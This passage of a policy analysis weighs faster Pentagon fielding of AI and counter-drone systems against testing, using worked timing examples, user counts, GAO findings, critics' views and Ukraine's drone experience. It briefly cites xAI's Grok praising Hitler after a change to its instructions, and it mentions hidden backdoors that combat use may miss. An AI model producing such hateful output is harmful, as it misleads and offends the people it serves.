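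Hegseth wants approvers to treat delay as an operational risk. If they don't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office. A refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the body that coordinates counter-drone work. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a version of the guidance dated 5 November, Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, had already used that phrase in the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*.

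Counting the risks of delay helps to offset authorising officials' incentive to put off decisions, but fielding a system sooner can be riskier than waiting. Suppose a base expects one damaging drone attack every 100 months, and a new jammer would stop half of them. Waiting a month for the jammer then adds a 0.5 per cent risk of damage. Suppose also that a month-long safety review has a 4 per cent chance of finding that the jammer disrupts helicopter navigation, and that this fault, if missed, would cause an equally bad accident one time in four. Skipping the review then adds a 1 per cent risk, so the base should wait.

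If attacks came every 25 months, waiting a month would add a 2 per cent risk, and the base should switch the jammer on now. An interim approval to use it only when no helicopters were flying might be better than either switching it on without restrictions or waiting.

The procedure favours approval. An official who refuses has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, but an official who approves apparently does not, even though both decisions carry risk. The department's press release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members, so approvers have to decide what counts as "manageable".

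The rule against repeat safety reviews makes sense for unchanged hardware but is riskier for learned models, because a retrained recogniser can arrive on the same hardware under the same product name. The release limits the rule to the same "configuration", so a programme can treat every new model file as a new configuration until regression tests show that the old safety evidence still holds.

Sharing evidence should save time with less risk, because a second buyer can skip a test whose results already cover its own use. The task force is developing a marketplace where other agencies can see the department's test data and users' comments. Air University has published the official claim that the marketplace speeds up fielding.

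### Working out what to shorten

Suppose the invented drone needs six months of safety testing and 14 months of cybersecurity authorisation. Doing the two in parallel rather than in sequence cuts the total from 20 months to 14, the length of the authorisation.

| Plan | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Both in full | 20 months | 14 months |
| No safety testing | 14 months | 14 months |
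| Authorisation halved | 13 months | 7 months |
| Authorisation cut to one month | 7 months | 6 months |

If the programme already runs the safety tests and the authorisation in parallel, dropping the tests saves no time, because the drone would still be waiting for its authorisation. Halving the authorisation time saves seven months whether the two activities run in parallel or in sequence. If they run in parallel and authorisation takes less than six months, the safety tests finish last, and shortening authorisation further saves no time. A manager who wants to save time should therefore find out which activity finishes last before deciding what to cut.

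Parallel work has a cost, because a security change can void a safety test. In month 12, say, the security assessors might require new encryption that slows the drone's small computer, so that the model examines fewer pictures of each vehicle. If *t* is the month of the change and *r* the number of months of retesting it requires, and the authorisation itself stays on schedule, the programme finishes in month

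max(14, *t* + *r*)

If a change in month 12 required a full six-month retest, testing would end in month 18, four months late. The same change in month 8 would cause no delay, and neither would a change in month 12 that needed only a two-month regression test. Settling the design of the security features early can therefore save more time than shortening the tests.

A shorter authorisation leaves less time for such surprises. If it were planned to take seven months and the change came in month 6, a full retest would delay completion by five months, to month 12.

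The manager would do better to look early for faults that might force a redesign, and to save the long test that counts missed launchers for the version that the army intends to field. Starting the safety tests in month 8, after most security changes, so that they end with the authorisation would avoid some repeated work, but a bad result in month 13 would leave no time for a new design.

### The strategy of January 2026

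Hegseth set out current American policy on speed in an AI strategy dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it, though Hegseth does not define the term. He gives no evidence for the comparison, and no single answer could fit every system, because a model that sorts office mail badly wastes time, while one that fails to recognise launchers can get people killed.

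Under the strategy's best-known rule, which covers general-purpose models, CDAO must arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and the department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. The rule requires the department to be able to deploy a model within that time, so a commander who wanted another month of tests would not clearly be breaking it. But the criterion gives a supplier competing for a contract more reason to promise fast delivery than to help testers examine the model.

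Thirty days is enough for some tests. Testers could choose ten uses and give the model 299 tasks in each, enough to support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 per cent if it makes no serious errors. If two officers mark each answer and each takes ten minutes, marking all 2,990 answers would take about 1,000 hours, or a month's work for six people. The testers would need to have written the tasks in advance, and the tests would not cover red-team attacks or uses that nobody had listed.

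Having more suppliers adds to the work. According to War on the Rocks, the department began allowing frontier models from eight companies on its most highly classified networks on 1 May, up from one. If each company released a model every three months, there would be 32 a year, and the number of people marking answers would have to rise from six to 16. The article concludes that the department lacks capacity as well as permission, and that no waiver can supply the missing staff and computers.

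In the strategy, the barrier-removal team described earlier is a monthly Barrier Removal Board that also covers certification, contracting and hiring. It can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so it cannot cancel an operational test that Congress requires. But Directive 3000.09 and most of the department's test manuals are policy rather than law, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of them. The strategy does not specify what evidence a waiver needs, when it ends or who must be told about it. Those details would show whether the board was removing needless paperwork or useful tests.

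The strategy also specifies what officials should measure. CDAO reports each month on how quickly seven "pace-setting projects" deploy AI. The projects include drone swarms, AI agents for battle management, and GenAI.mil, a site that gives staff access to commercial models. Future funding is to depend mainly on usage and "mission impact". CDAO could count errors under mission impact, but the strategy does not require it to. A manager can also raise usage much more easily than prove that a tool has improved anyone's work.

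### User numbers and the July demonstrations

By May 2026 the Pentagon had about 1.5 million AI users, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) attributes that figure to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Most of the growth probably came from GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, a month before the strategy, so the strategy may have sped up the growth but did not start it.

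Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, testified on 14 May that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) also reports over 60,000 AI agents on the platform. By those figures, about one user in 40 had received its training, although some may have learned elsewhere. Smith's article, published eight days later, puts the number of agents in the hundreds of thousands, so the two counts may cover different things.

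User counts measure access to a tool rather than effective use of it. Suppose that in a hypothetical office 1,000 people open an account, 400 return in an average week, 300 of those use the tool for tasks it does well, and 200 of those 300 check its answers. The office could truthfully report 1,000 users, but perhaps only 200 are using the tool effectively. To find out whether the tool had improved their work, the office would still have to compare it with what they produced before.

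Stanley has stronger evidence of use for Maven. He says it has more than 50,000 users and that AI cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He credits Maven and the department's data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. These wartime results measure speed and volume, but Stanley gives no rate of mistaken targets and no estimate of how many strikes would have gone ahead without the software. Maven began in 2017, and he describes its success as the product of a seven-year effort.

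The seven projects were due to give their first demonstrations to users within six months, by 9 July. War on the Rocks reported in August that the department had missed this deadline and said nothing about the projects' status. The claim comes from a single commentary by critics who think the strategy neglects testing, and the department may have held some demonstrations in secret. But because the strategy makes speed its main measure, the department should publish whether it kept to the timetable.

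Moving from a trial to regular use was already difficult before the strategy. MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI* describes a 2025 survey of defence IT leaders in which fewer than a quarter had extended AI across their organisations' work, and 88 per cent said their organisations were more likely to start a new pilot than to expand an existing one. The most common reasons given for stalled projects were insufficient cybersecurity planning (44 per cent), governance and compliance (43) and lack of funding (39). The survey recorded opinions and did not measure delays. The first two reasons also suggest different remedies, since poor security planning calls for starting security work earlier, while compliance obstacles may call for fewer rules.

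### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. In his speech introducing the strategy, reported by the War Department, he said the department now treats barriers to authorisation and testing "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". An enemy that improves its drones every few weeks can make a carefully tested defence obsolete before it arrives. It is also hard to identify the soldiers whom a delayed system would have saved.

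That difficulty also makes the claim hard to prove. Officials have not published a count of deaths that faster approval would have prevented, and individual accounts of fixes stuck in a queue don't show how common the problem is. An estimate would have to combine the length of the delay with the harm the system would have prevented in that time. The harm prevented depends on how well the system works, so the estimate would still require performance tests.

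### The case that testing speeds adoption

GAO thinks responsible development helps the Pentagon adopt AI faster. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO believes a properly staffed Responsible AI Division would bring CDAO closer to its own goal of speed. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports GAO's warning that staffing and coordination gaps could slow fielding. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as "operationally effective AI". If he is right, skipping tests may speed up a programme's delivery without getting useful systems to troops any earlier.

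Testing could save time by finding faults while they are still easy to fix and by persuading people to use the product. GAO has better evidence for the first. After comparing Pentagon test policies with companies' practices, it concluded in December 2025 that earlier, repeated testing could make acquisition faster and more efficient. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, which called for formalising users' involvement in the Navy's test plans. The companies are a useful model, but they may also be fast because they have simpler products or better engineers.

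Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, says soldiers reject tools they don't trust. In FedTech's *Army CTO Puts Near-Term AI Bets on Airspace Management, Decision Support* (2025), he recalls a Ranger whose radio failed in a firefight and who never used it again. The story shows how one failure can end a soldier's use of a product, but Miller concluded from it that developers should work with units in the field. Hegseth wants that too, so the story supports field trials at least as much as formal tests before fielding.

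People also adopt tools without waiting for evidence. GenAI.mil gained over a million users in months, and the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, described earlier, found that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it too much. Trying an office tool carries little risk for users, so testing may barely affect how many sign up. Testing is more likely to affect the adoption of equipment that soldiers' lives depend on, because they have strong reasons to find out whether it works.

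### The criticism that safeguards are disappearing

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that the department is encouraging faster adoption without the rigorous checks that have existed since the 1980s. The AI Now Institute reproduces her comments, which concern four contracts for commercial AI models and apparently date from mid-2025, before the January strategy. She thinks independent assessment is a core requirement for military systems and doubts that the four models would meet normal defence standards.

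The staff cuts at DOT&E support part of her argument, since fewer people now assess more programmes each. But Congress still requires operational tests of major weapons, so the department has weakened this safeguard but not abolished it. The cuts also do not prove that a dangerous system has reached troops.

Khlaaf also cites xAI's Grok, which praised Hitler in 2025 after the company changed Grok's standing instructions. The incident shows that a supplier can alter a model's behaviour without retraining it. This matters most for models that a supplier can change remotely, and less for those on the isolated networks described earlier.

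### Which claims have measurements behind them

| Claim | Measurement | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI has grown very quickly | Officials' counts of users | Figures for regular use and quality of work |
| AI makes targeting faster | Stanley's times and strike totals | Error rates and an outside check |
| Slow approval costs lives | None published | Estimates of losses that a delayed system would have prevented |
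| Early testing shortens acquisition | GAO's comparison with companies | Times from similar defence programmes |
| Troops adopt tested systems faster because they trust them | Stories and related experiments, but no direct measurement | A comparison of similar tools with different amounts of testing |
| Safeguards have weakened | Cuts to test staff and oversight | Faults that a full staff would have caught |

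An army could test several of these claims while fielding the drone. Suppose 20 battalions want it but only ten can have it in the first three months. If the army chose those ten at random, it could compare how many launchers each group found in time and how many false alarms reached commanders. It could also measure how often the first group still used the drone after three months. If it gave half of the first group the full test report, it could see whether those battalions used the drone more, or more carefully. With ten battalions in each group, only large differences would show clearly.

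### Ukraine's rapid fielding

Stanley wants the Pentagon to learn from Ukraine, which makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000, and sends improved versions to the front very quickly. His statement doesn't cover how well those drones work, and other evidence is mixed. In a 2025 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. They also credited tactical drones with about two-thirds of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

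Both can be true because the drones are cheap. If a $500 drone succeeds one time in five, each success costs $2,500, far less than the armoured vehicle it might destroy. A failed drone also usually harms nobody on its own side. But if the hypothetical surveillance drone fails, a battalion may drive into missile range, so the army can't make up for a high failure rate by buying more of them.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software which steers a drone through the last part of its flight could raise the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures come from developers and users in a war rather than a controlled trial, and users may have sent the newest drones against the easiest targets. If the figures are even roughly right, though, waiting a year for a perfect version would have meant many more missed targets.

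Ukrainian crews test weapons in combat. They film their attacks, tell manufacturers what failed and stop ordering what doesn't work. Holliday and colleagues reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that soldiers of Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. This is a clearer case than Miller's radio of users rejecting unreliable equipment. It also shows that fast fielding may reveal a fault quickly, but through failed attacks.

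The Pentagon is moving in the same direction with Project Agincourt, the team building the Autonomous Warfare Command. MeriTalk quotes the project's leaders as promising to use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. Their letter of 19 October gives no date for the start of operational testing. Combat provides the most realistic evidence available, but it is a poor way to find rare faults and hidden backdoors, and a peacetime army gets very little of it. Systems that can kill their own users or bystanders still need testing before they reach the front.

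### Chinese concern about unreliable AI

The argument that slow approval gives rivals an advantage depends on how fast they can field systems that work. In a 2024 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence specialists. Many of the writers worried that poor data, vulnerable networks and untrustworthy AI would hold back the Chinese military. If that is still true, China can't gain a lasting lead just by approving its systems faster, because it faces the same problem of showing that they work.

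The evidence is limited because it comes from journal writers rather than commanders, and specialists who want research money have a reason to stress shortcomings. The articles also predate the models now in use. Concern about reliability may even lead China to test more thoroughly and then field better systems, so this concern is no reason for the United States to relax.

Stanley's own testimony fits poorly with the claim that America is losing ground at the approval stage. He says that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding" and that their adversaries' only winning strategy is to control the means of producing AI. He cites estimates that China has invested $150–300 billion in the energy and computing behind AI, against tens of billions in coordinated federal spending in the United States. That comparison leaves out the hundreds of billions more that private American companies have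 spent. But if the contest is mainly over computing power, shortening a safety test by a month will do little to help America win it.
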